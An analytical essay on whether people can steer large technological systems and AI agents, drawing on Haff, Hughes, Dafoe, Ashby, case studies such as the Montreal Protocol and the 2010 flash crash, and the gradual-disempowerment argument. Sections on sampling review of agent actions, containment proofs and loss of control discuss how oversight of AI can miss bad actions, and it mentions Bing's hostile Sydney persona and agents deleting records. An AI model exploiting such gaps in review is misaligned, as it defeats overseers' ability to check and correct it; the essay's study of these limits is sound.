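Finally, the rule of provision requires the technosphere to keep most of its people alive and able to work, just as a railway has to maintain its tracks. Provision and performance reinforce each other. Smartphones, for example, created a market for apps, which gave people new things to make and buy. Haff doubts that this growth is stable and suggests that global warming might one day leave the technosphere unable to provide for people.

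### How much of this is physics?

Some aspects of large-scale technology are outside human control because they depend on physical laws, which no vote or treaty can change. Anything that does work needs energy, and its waste has to go somewhere. Haff argues from the second law of thermodynamics that a lasting technosphere must eventually recycle whatever waste its surroundings can't. Ribeiro Mendes (2021) points out in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* that the technosphere recycles less well than the older spheres of air, water, rock and life.

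Haff acknowledges that the rules are "less crisp" than laws of physics and come more from qualitative observation than from experiments. The two rules about size also prove less than they seem to. Haff grants that a person can move a single transistor by using a microscope with a manipulator arm, which gives indirect but precise access. If indirect access can be precise at smaller scales, it might be at larger ones too. The rule of impotence implies only that a voter can't influence a power grid alone, so one who acts through a party and a parliament could still have real influence on it.

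Haff's account of purpose is further from physics. *Technosphere* (Haff 2023) adds a "rule of agency", by which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival, even if it has no consciousness or intention. Haff had earlier argued for something similar, on the grounds that a long-lived system must be good at finding energy, or it would have run down before anyone could discuss it. But this is a selection effect. The fact that a system has lasted doesn't show that it has survival as its purpose, just as the age of a bridge doesn't show that it would resist demolition.

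It is also unclear what would count as the technosphere's death. A technosphere powered by sunlight would have survived just as well as one powered by coal. So even if Haff is right that the system preserves itself, the rule doesn't settle most arguments about technology.

Another part of the argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy production, which holds that certain systems with energy flowing through them settle into the state that produces entropy fastest. Roughly, they turn useful energy into waste heat as quickly as conditions allow. If the principle applied to technology, technology's energy use would tend to rise whatever anyone wanted. *From tools to technosphere* (Szerszynski, 2019) treats it as a principle that planetary subsystems follow. But physicists have not proved it in general, and "as quickly as conditions allow" is a large qualification because the conditions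 include laws, taxes and treaties.

In the 2023 entry, Haff argues more simply that when energy is abundant, a system has more ways to increase its energy use than to hold it at a fixed level. That is true, but the system also has more ways to decrease its energy use than to hold it fixed, so counting the possibilities doesn't show which way it will go. Something has to push energy use up, such as firms that profit from growth or people who want warmer houses, and the argument then becomes an economic one.

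Much of the rest is analogy. In a conversation with Hörl in Berlin, Haff said that people have authority locally but at the large scale are "like a molecule in a wave". He illustrates autonomy with a driverless car, which has to brake and swerve by itself to get through a city. The example counts against his claim, because the passenger still chooses where the car goes.

### Collective agency

Unlike molecules in a wave, people can study the systems they live in and change their behaviour as a result. In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), Jonathan Donges, Wolfgang Lucht, Finn Müller-Hansen and Will Steffen object that in Haff's theory this makes no difference to the technosphere, which they regard as perhaps the theory's most fundamental fault. As Earth system researchers, they accept treating technology as a planetary force. They also agree that individuals can't influence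 it at the scale that matters and that it is hard to redirect. For example, owners of coal mines and pipelines want their money back, and a rapid move to renewable energy would make those investments worthless.

Donges and colleagues disagree with Haff about institutions. He includes governments and campaigning organisations in the technosphere, alongside power lines. They treat institutions as separate from technology, and argue that individuals influence institutions, which in turn influence technology. They call the influence of institutions "macro-agency", or collective agency. They stress that it arises from networks of individuals and is not an independent will. Its habits and rules make it slower than a person. So even if a householder can't close a coal plant, their country may be able to. Their examples are Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power and the worldwide ban on CFCs, the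 chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Separating parliaments from the technosphere makes it possible to observe people controlling it. If parliaments are counted as part of the technosphere, a law against a chemical is just the technosphere altering itself, and nothing could ever count as evidence of human control.

Another, weaker argument of theirs is that if Haff were right, efforts such as the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile. That would be sad, but it isn't evidence against him. Haff rightly replied in 2023 that physical necessity limits which goals are achievable.

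Donges and colleagues also report a finding that favours Haff, although they don't present it that way. World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), simulates population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution, but includes no planner who looks ahead and chooses a better path. Yet it did a "remarkably good job" of matching the real world's course from the early 1970s on. Apparently, one could predict the main trends reasonably well for four decades by assuming that nobody was steering. This doesn't prove that nobody could have steered, but optimists about collective agency have to explain why it had so little visible effect on the global totals.

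### What Haff could answer

Haff could reply that institutions are also large systems. A government needs tax revenue, which depends on a working economy, which depends on energy. The rules of performance and provision would then apply to ministers too, and people acting collectively could do only what keeps the system going.

He could also reinterpret the successes. In 2014 he speculated that stress from climate change might bring about "thermostatic" behaviour, in which the technosphere starts to limit itself. A climate treaty would then be an early sign of self-regulation rather than of human control. But then no treaty could count against the theory, because a failed one would be taken to show that people are powerless and a successful one that the system regulates itself.

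*The Anthropocene Illusion* (Haff 2018) borrows its title phrase from the philosopher Erich Hörl and uses it for the belief that only humans (and perhaps some animals) have agency. For example, someone orders a book online, receives it a few days later, and takes this as proof that human wishes run the world. People could draw the same conclusion from a successful ban on a technology, but the ban may have worked because it did not disrupt the system. This explanation can be tested by looking for cases in which people gave up a technology that was still useful to them.

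Haff's proposal is hard to reconcile with his theory. He thinks people face a dilemma, since better lives require ever more energy and no system can increase its energy use for ever. As a short-run compromise, he suggests that people support rising energy use and the technosphere "acquiesces" in directing the energy to things like medicine and removing carbon from the air. But the technosphere can't agree to a compromise. If energy did go to carbon removal, it would be because governments and companies had decided to spend money on it. They would then be setting a goal for the system, which is a large part of control. Ribeiro Mendes, who follows Haff closely, reaches a similar position. He accepts that the technosphere is increasingly autonomous, but adds that it can become aware of its own functioning through its human parts, and that only people can solve the problem of its sustainability.

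### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between Ellul's and the view that society can make whatever technology it likes. His main case against determinism was London's electricity supply. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares it with Chicago's early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one consolidated system with a few large power stations and low costs, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies. A Londoner could use a different kind of electricity at home, at the office and under the street lights.

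Britain's electricity systems stayed local because of Parliament, although British engineers were as good as any. From 1882, Parliament regulated electricity so that it stayed within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, some of them medieval. Local governments didn't want a system that stretched beyond their borders because they could not regulate or buy it. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes also cites small-town councils in Victorian England that stopped electrification for years. He concluded from episodes like these that technology is quite tamable.

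Keeping the technology under control made electricity in London more expensive, and people used less of it. The arrangement did not last. In 1926 Parliament set up a central board to build a national grid.

Hughes also knew that systems become harder to change, which he called "technological momentum". *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) identifies this as an important concept in his work. Engineers, investors and town councils can influence a young system. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, university departments, lenders and regulators, and the people and institutions involved have reasons to continue in the same direction. On this view, as the essay *Momentum* explains, the course of technology isn't predetermined, but people aren't free to make whatever they please, and some of the forces that steer development come from technology itself.

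Momentum explains much of what Haff describes without giving the technosphere a purpose, because a system can be hard to redirect even if it has no goal. Unlike Haff's theory, it also predicts that systems become harder to steer as they age, so the best time to steer them is early.

### Competition

Momentum doesn't explain why so many societies with different values end up with similar technologies. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism called "military-economic adaptationism". Groups that adopt technologies which make them richer or stronger tend to outcompete, conquer or be copied by groups that don't. People in every group may choose freely, but over time competition selects among their choices. Dafoe thinks this reconciles the two camps, because the answer depends above all on scale. A historian who studies one company or town will find people shaping technology,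 but the opposite influence appears in studies of many states over centuries.

Japan's Tokugawa shoguns chose to restrain firearms, and their restraint lasted until a stronger rival threatened the country. Japan was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners, and its rulers let firearms stagnate for over two centuries. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan was building a modern army.

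Dafoe's account is the most worrying of these for anyone who hopes to keep control through institutions, because collective agency, as Donges and colleagues use the term, belongs to particular institutions, such as states, and these institutions compete with each other. But if competition removes choices, people should have more control where they can agree to stop competing or where a technology gives no great advantage.

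### Three attempts to change course

CFCs were profitable chemicals used to cool refrigerators, propel sprays and blow foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first aimed only to halve the use of the main CFCs. They tightened it as the evidence grew, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2066. According to a NASA-led simulation from 2009, continued growth in CFCs would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

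People saw where a worldwide industry was heading, disliked it and changed it. Haff could say, largely correctly, that the technosphere gave up nothing, because refrigerators kept running on other chemicals. But the switch to those chemicals was the change people made. Many of the replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. When monitoring data showed in 2018 that somebody was making one of the banned CFCs again, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The industry was responding to human reasons, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking.

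Germany's nuclear exit is a harder case for Haff's argument, because the country gave up working reactors. At the start of 2011 it had 17, which had supplied about 22 per cent of its electricity the year before. The government had just extended their operating lives, but within months of the Fukushima accident that March it reversed itself and closed eight of them. The last three shut down in April 2023. The state agreed to pay the operators about €2.4 billion in compensation. Many people think the decision was a mistake, since Germany could have closed coal plants instead, but even a mistaken decision can be an exercise of control. Over the same years the share of renewables in German electricity rose from about 17 per cent to more than half.

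Germany's exit did not change the course of nuclear power elsewhere. More than 400 reactors continued to run in other countries, and some governments are building more. Dafoe's view would lead one to expect this pattern, in which a single rich country had the means to drop a technology but its choice did not bind its neighbours.

Haff's best evidence is fossil fuel use. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry were more than 60 per cent higher in 2023 than in 1990. Coal, oil and gas supplied about 86 per cent of the world's primary energy in 2000 and over 81 per cent in 2023, when the total amount burned reached a record. Donges and colleagues cited Germany's energy transition, the plans that followed the 2015 Paris agreement and the campaign for investors to sell fossil-fuel shares as arguable signs of collective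 agency, but these had little visible effect on the global totals by 2023.

Individual countries did much better. Britain got about 40 per cent of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. The cost of solar electricity fell by around 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, partly because German subsidies created a market for panels, which Chinese factories then made in enormous numbers. So people have been able to exert control here too, though slowly, and much of the effort went into producing a substitute good enough that others would want it.

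### What made steering possible, and does it hold for AI?

The cases differ in ways that go some way towards explaining the results.

| Condition | CFCs | German nuclear power | Fossil fuels | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, a few utilities | No | Partly |
| Available substitutes | Yes, within a few years | Yes, at a cost | Only recently for many uses | For some tasks |
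| Visible harm | Yes | A visible accident abroad | Slow and spread out | Accidents yes, loss of direction hardly |
| Little to gain by holding out | Yes, after trade limits | Not needed for a national exit | No | No |

CFCs were much easier to phase out because few companies made them. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and in 1988 it promised to stop. Production of the most capable AI models looks similarly concentrated, since only a few companies can train them and even fewer can make the chips. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, which is not true of a chemical plant, so control over AI producers is most useful before publication.

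Substitutes for AI agents are harder to judge. People used CFCs largely for cooling, which other chemicals could also provide. Firms use AI agents to get work done quickly and cheaply, and people or ordinary software can often do the same work, but more slowly or at higher cost. If the worry is about agents that act without supervision, however, the relevant substitute is an agent that asks permission more often. Such agents are easy to build, but it is unclear how much speed their owners would lose. The history of solar panels suggests that governments can narrow the gap between a technology and its substitute if they fund the substitute early.

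AI meets the condition of visible harm least well. Satellites could map the ozone hole, and anyone could understand the map. It is also easy to see when an agent deletes a company's records. A gradual loss of human control is harder to see, because services keep working while fewer people are able to change them. This makes AI more like carbon dioxide than CFCs, except that thermometers can measure warming and no comparable instrument measures the loss of control.

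Rivalry, the first condition in Dafoe's mechanism, is also stronger for AI than it was for CFCs. Armies and companies both expect AI to give them an advantage over their rivals, whereas CFCs gave armies none. However, Hughes's concept of momentum gives a reason to act soon, because AI agents are much newer than coal power and fewer firms have built their business around them. The Montreal Protocol also shows that governments can change what rivals stand to gain. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join lost access to most of its market. A comparable agreement on AI could restrict the sale of advanced chips, but countries that could make their own would have less reason to join.

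## Can people control systems faster and more complex than themselves?

People were able to phase out CFCs partly because they understood what the chemicals did and had years to replace them. AI agents may act in too many ways, or too quickly, for people to manage them the same way. If so, people could lose control of them even if every owner and government wanted to keep it. Some arguments for this come from mathematics, and others from markets where computers already trade faster than anyone can follow.

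### Ashby's counting argument

Haff took his rule of control from the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" means the number of different possibilities. Ashby's proof uses a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. When a disturbance occurs, the regulator (a person or a machine) sees it and picks a response, and the cell where that row and column cross is the outcome. A good regulator keeps the number of different outcomes small.

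Suppose someone heats a room with a heater that is either on or off:

| Weather | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Very cold | 10°C | 15°C |
| Cold | 15°C | 20°C |
| Mild | 20°C | 25°C |
| Hot | 25°C | 30°C |

Turning the heater on in very cold weather and off in cold weather gives 15°C both times. Turning it on in mild weather and off in hot weather gives 25°C. This strategy leaves two possible temperatures, the fewest any strategy can achieve.

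This is because no temperature appears twice in the same column. With two columns, a temperature can appear in at most two rows, so four rows need at least two temperatures. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, an outcome can appear in at most c rows, so there must be at least r/c different outcomes. A team that faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance with 10 responses will get at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes. Ashby also wrote the law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

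A regulator that always does the same thing will often get the same outcome from several disturbances, but the proof assumes that each disturbance would lead to a different one. Thick walls, for example, keep a room at much the same temperature in several kinds of weather. Ashby extended the law to cover this buffering. If each response gives the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With k = 20, the team's 100 outcomes become 5. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as its surroundings, is false because it leaves out buffering. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons.

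The law also applies only to the number of outcomes, whether or not they are good. The operators at Bayonne, for example, don't mind which of a hundred places a container ends up in, as long as the crane can find it again. A regulator with enough responses can still fail if none of them leads to the outcome it wants.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook other ways of controlling things. Ashby would have agreed in part, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three can't. So the law alone can't show that people will lose control of AI agents. Somebody would also have to show that the agents' behaviour varies in a thousand ways that matter and that nothing buffers it.

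### Rules, limits and delegation

Ashby applied his law to dictators. By his measure, Hitler's control over Germany, which people commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". One person can't take in or send out enough information to direct a country in detail, so the millions of people who obeyed Hitler's orders had to work out most of what they did for themselves or learn it from other officials.

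The standard answer to the law is that a regulator can reduce the variety it has to deal with. Ashby's list of options includes accepting a wider range of outcomes, increasing the regulator's capacity and finding out that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. He calls this smaller variety a constraint, and he thinks finding one is the only real hope when the regulator's capacity is fixed. People can also create constraints. The cranes at Bayonne don't move until the truck driver is standing on the pad, so they don't have to predict where the driver will walk. Similarly, a spending limit means that an agent's owner doesn't have to consider what it might do with a million pounds. But rules and limits also block useful actions, such as buying a bargain that costs slightly more than the limit.

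Delegation can achieve much more. In one of Ashby's examples, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't do it by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it if they become mechanics and maintain an air conditioner in each room. Ashby also calculates the gain for a simpler case, a water bath that needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day. That requires 36,500 decisions a year between heating and cooling, or 36,500 bits. If building a thermostat takes about 1,000 bits, the builder gets back roughly 36 times as much regulation in a year as they put in.

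Ashby insists that the extra capacity must have a source. The air conditioner gets the temperature directly from the room, and the mechanic never learns it. This makes delegation efficient, but a mechanic may not find out that a conditioner is keeping a room at the wrong temperature until somebody complains. The delegator also gives up part of the decision, as when someone says that a new car must cost less than £1,000 and lets their spouse choose the rest.

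*Reflections on organization, emergence, and control in sociotechnical systems* (De Florio, 2014) describes a similar problem in organisations, where every level of a strict hierarchy is a possible bottleneck and point of failure. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, official responders failed to use help that citizens and private groups could have given. De Florio prefers organisations whose lower levels can form teams across ranks without waiting for orders, but concedes that these can be harder to control and verify. Similarly, a company that lets its AI agents recruit one another for a task could avoid some bottlenecks, but the agents could be harder to control and verify.

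People can also steer a system that they can't predict. *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* (Pickering, 2025) describes how engineers did this on the Colorado River. The Glen Canyon Dam, completed in 1963, held back sediment, so sandbanks downstream eroded and native fish and plants declined. In 1983 an emergency release of water happened to rebuild the sandbanks for a while. The dam's operators then began staging artificial floods, monitoring the results and adjusting the next flood. Later they timed the floods for when heavy rain had filled two tributaries with sediment, which worked better, although the sandbanks still erode between floods.

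Pickering sees this as the opposite of control, because the engineers find out what the river tends to do and adapt to it. But they also have a goal, notice when they miss it and adjust what they do, which is most of what control involves. The method worked because they had time to learn and a bad flood didn't destroy the canyon. It would suit an agent that answers customers' letters better than one that can delete a company's only records.

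### Reading a sample

Someone who delegates work to an agent will want to check it, but usually can't read everything. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer reads 30 at random. Each bad action has a 97 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent. The reviewer therefore catches at least one bad action on about 26 per cent of days. To do so on 95 per cent of days, the reviewer would have to read roughly 260 actions a day.

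This assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action they read, but in tests reviewers often fail to. If the reviewer recognised only half, the 26 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent.

The reviewer is more likely to catch a fault that recurs every day. If they read 30 actions a day for ten days, their chance of catching at least one bad action rises to about 95 per cent, but by then the agent has taken 100 bad actions. That may be acceptable if they are clumsy emails, but not if they are payments to the wrong supplier.

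Reviewers also catch more bad actions when they know where to look. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 actions are hard to undo, and 8 of the 10 bad ones are among them. A reviewer who picks all 30 from those 50 will catch at least one bad action more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and nearly five on average, with the same effort as before. This is an example of Ashby's constraint. However, the reviewer will never see the two bad actions outside the group.

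### Can a program check every other program?

A computer could read all 1,000 actions or, better still, examine the agent's program before anyone runs it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such check can work in general. They use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people.

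Their argument relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Roughly, if there were such a procedure, somebody could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish, and then did the opposite.

Now suppose that a perfect harm checker existed. Given any program and any input, it would always finish and correctly answer whether running the program would harm people. The proof then goes as follows:

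1. Take any program T, with any input I. Running T inside an isolated computer harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T halts, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. Ask the checker whether the new program is harmful. Its answer also reveals whether T halts.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect checker can't exist.

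The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It applies just as well to a checker for word processors, because somebody could write a word processor that ran T and then did damage. The paper acknowledges that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war, but it questions whether such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. It may well not be, but the reason would be that such a machine is capable and unfamiliar, and the theorem doesn't deal with either property.

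### Building systems that people can check

The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. People who build a system can choose to write a program that is easy to check. For example, anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and then quits will stop, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will.

Alfonseca and colleagues give a good example, although they use it to make the opposite point. A "busy beaver" is the program that, among very simple programs of a given size, writes the most marks before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the question was still open even for programs with five internal states, where the record-holder ran for 47,176,870 steps and about 40 other programs remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof,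 which confirmed the record. The general problem is still undecidable, and programs with six states are still much too hard, but people got a definite answer for programs with five.

The paper's definition of containment is also very demanding. A machine is containable only if some strategy stops it whenever it would do harm *and* lets it run otherwise. In practice, a checker can classify programs as harmful, harmless or undecided, and its owner can refuse to run the undecided ones. This will block some harmless programs. Banks make the same kind of mistake when they decline unusual but honest payments, and most customers put up with it.

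Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way, because it would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But it is possible to prove properties of a program written in a general language. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says.

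Their point about the world is stronger. Engineers can specify what an operating system should do, but nobody has a precise specification of "harms no one", so there is nothing definite to prove about an agent that writes letters and bargains with strangers. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by verifying the systems around the agent instead of the agent itself. If Alder's bank refuses any payment that takes the day's total above £5,000, nobody has to predict what the agent will try to buy. The bank's software only has to add and compare, which is easy to verify. The agent may still waste £5,000 on bad oak, so the limit caps the loss without making the agent trustworthy.

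### Markets faster than people

Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator acts before the outcome is fixed. In stock markets, a person often can't. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden swings. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same pattern upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or more than ten per trading day. A chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that the king is in danger.

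Nobody could have intervened during one of these swings. But in 2012, Golub, Keane and Poon traced such swings largely to the way US rules split trading between exchanges and to a type of order that those rules allowed. If they are right, people still had a good deal of influence over how often the swings happened.

The crash of 6 May 2010 lasted longer, and US regulators reconstructed it in detail in a report that September. Prices had already been falling because of fears about Greek debt.

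| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. |
| 2:41 | High-frequency trading firms, which have bought many of the contracts, start selling them again. Volume rises, so the program sells faster. |
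| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and end up with only about 200 more. The price falls 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds. |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically pauses trading in the contract for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then begins to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares crash anyway. Some trade for a cent, and others for $100,000. |
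| About 3:00 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels. |

The program that started the selling followed its instructions. It treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from firms trading the same contracts among themselves. A human trader would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed. The sale took about 20 minutes, while other large sales of this kind had taken hours.

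People did intervene that afternoon, with mixed results. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could work out what was going on. Some firms then withdrew from the market. This was sensible for each firm, but it left few buyers for ordinary shares, and prices fell further. After the close, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 level.

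### Is a preset halt human control?

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. It was applying a rule, set earlier by a person, that trading should stop if the next few trades could move the price too far. No one at the exchange made the decision at that moment. The pause was long enough for a trading program to find new buyers but too short for a person to understand the crash.

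People can still be in control when software acts for them, just as someone who sets an alarm clock decides when to wake up, even though they are asleep when it rings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition allows for this, since the responsible person need not be present when the system acts. In Ashby's terms, the exchange's staff were too slow to regulate the price, so they built a simple regulator that was fast enough.

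A preset halt is therefore a form of human control, but a limited one. It responds only to what its designers thought to measure. The pause in Chicago covered one futures contract, so it didn't directly stop trading in the shares that were crashing elsewhere. A preset halt also works only if the system can stop safely, as a market can for five seconds and an aircraft in flight can't. The regulators' timeline suggests that the pause helped, but we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without it.

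The people in charge also have to be able to change a rule when it works badly. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a main share index moved by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Both limits were triggered on the first trading day. Three days later the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading halted. The regulator suspended the rule that night. After the 2010 crash, US regulators added halts for individual shares, which they later replaced with limits on how far a price could move. In both countries people were far too slow to manage the crash itself, but they revised the rules within days or months.

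### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 website owners had to stop their systems by hand. An estimated 70 per cent of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Pearlman (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell* that in early August the security firm Calif, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way for an attacker to take control of a server that uses PHP. A small group kept this secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

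The PHP project released the repair on 21 October, earlier than planned, because details had leaked the day before. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. The FBI advised owners to take their sites offline if they couldn't update them immediately, according to Hays Post's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could install the repair safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The Dutch national cybersecurity centre took down its own website, according to 阿利恩 Alion's *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (2026).

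Going offline is a crude response, but it needs very little variety. An owner doesn't have to know which attack is coming, because a disconnected site is closed to all of them. Ashby compared this kind of defence to a tortoise's shell, and contrasted it with a fencer who has to watch and parry every thrust. Going offline also keeps visitors out. Britain could accept that because, as a government spokeswoman told reporters, no large critical public services were affected. A hospital that ran its admissions through a vulnerable site would have had a much harder choice.

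The fear of being too slow was reasonable. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch was released, and reports mass activity soon after the release. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government. But the feared wave of successful attacks was hard to find, as the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to settle because the shutdowns may be one reason the damage was small.

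Much of the delay had little to do with human reaction times. Don Smith of the security firm Sophos, whom Alion cites, thought the biggest challenge was finding every place where PHP was running, since it can sit inside other products without their users' knowledge. The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026) reported that experts expected the full repair to take weeks, months or longer. A volunteer prepared the installable packages for the emergency release, and EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) describes how few people do the language's security work. Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reported that some of these people had known about the bug for two years. More maintainers and a better record of where the software runs would have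 given the defenders more time without requiring anyone to think as fast as a machine.

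## Would people keep their influence if their work were no longer needed?

The 700 lashers at Rotterdam, who fasten containers, could stop a highly automated port because the terminals needed them, even though they were no faster than its computers. If a machine could do the job just as cheaply, they could stay at home for a year without delaying anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly everybody could lose influence in a similar way. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over their roles, without any AI seizing power.

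### The argument, premise by premise

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may chase the rewards more effectively than people do.
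5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to correct the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

The second premise is the unusual one. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of it for over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas don't have to care about a customer to supply coffee, because they want the customer's money. The customer has that money mainly because somebody wants their work. If no employer wanted that work, the customer would need another source of money before anyone had a reason to supply the coffee.

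Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend their rights, even in South Korea and Taiwan when they were autocracies. A dictator's police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated police would refuse only if somebody had built them to.

Culture is a less familiar case. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast its human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it. Those texts became training data for later models, and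 a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The example shows that a machine-made pattern can persist, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so it doesn't show that a culture can do without people.

All of this could happen without anyone wanting it. Dafoe's point about competition also applies to office work, where a firm that checks every AI decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. A company can copy a trained model for the price of the computing, whereas a new human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety laws for their workers, with few equivalents for AI. Even expecting automation can help bring it about. Students who think AI will soon do all translation won't train as translators, and the shortage gives publishers another reason to use AI.

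Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier machines, which replaced workers but left other things for people to do. In their view, a calculator did the arithmetic but somebody still had to decide what to calculate, and AI may take over that decision too. The rest of their argument depends on this forecast of what AI will be able to do. They also present a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before every task is automated. If the model is right, a decade of good wages would not show that the danger had passed.

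The fifth premise is meant as a response to the hope that one part of society will correct another. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence laws and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from automation could use theirs to influence the rules on automation. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they no longer depend on employers, but they depend much more on the state.

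### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of economic and political influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or protect basic freedoms. This could happen in a wealthy economy, for example if AI-run businesses outbid households for land and energy, or if shops stopped stocking things that only poor customers wanted.

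The paper compares the relative kind to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of their artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people with it, but these peoples have little influence over the states they live in.

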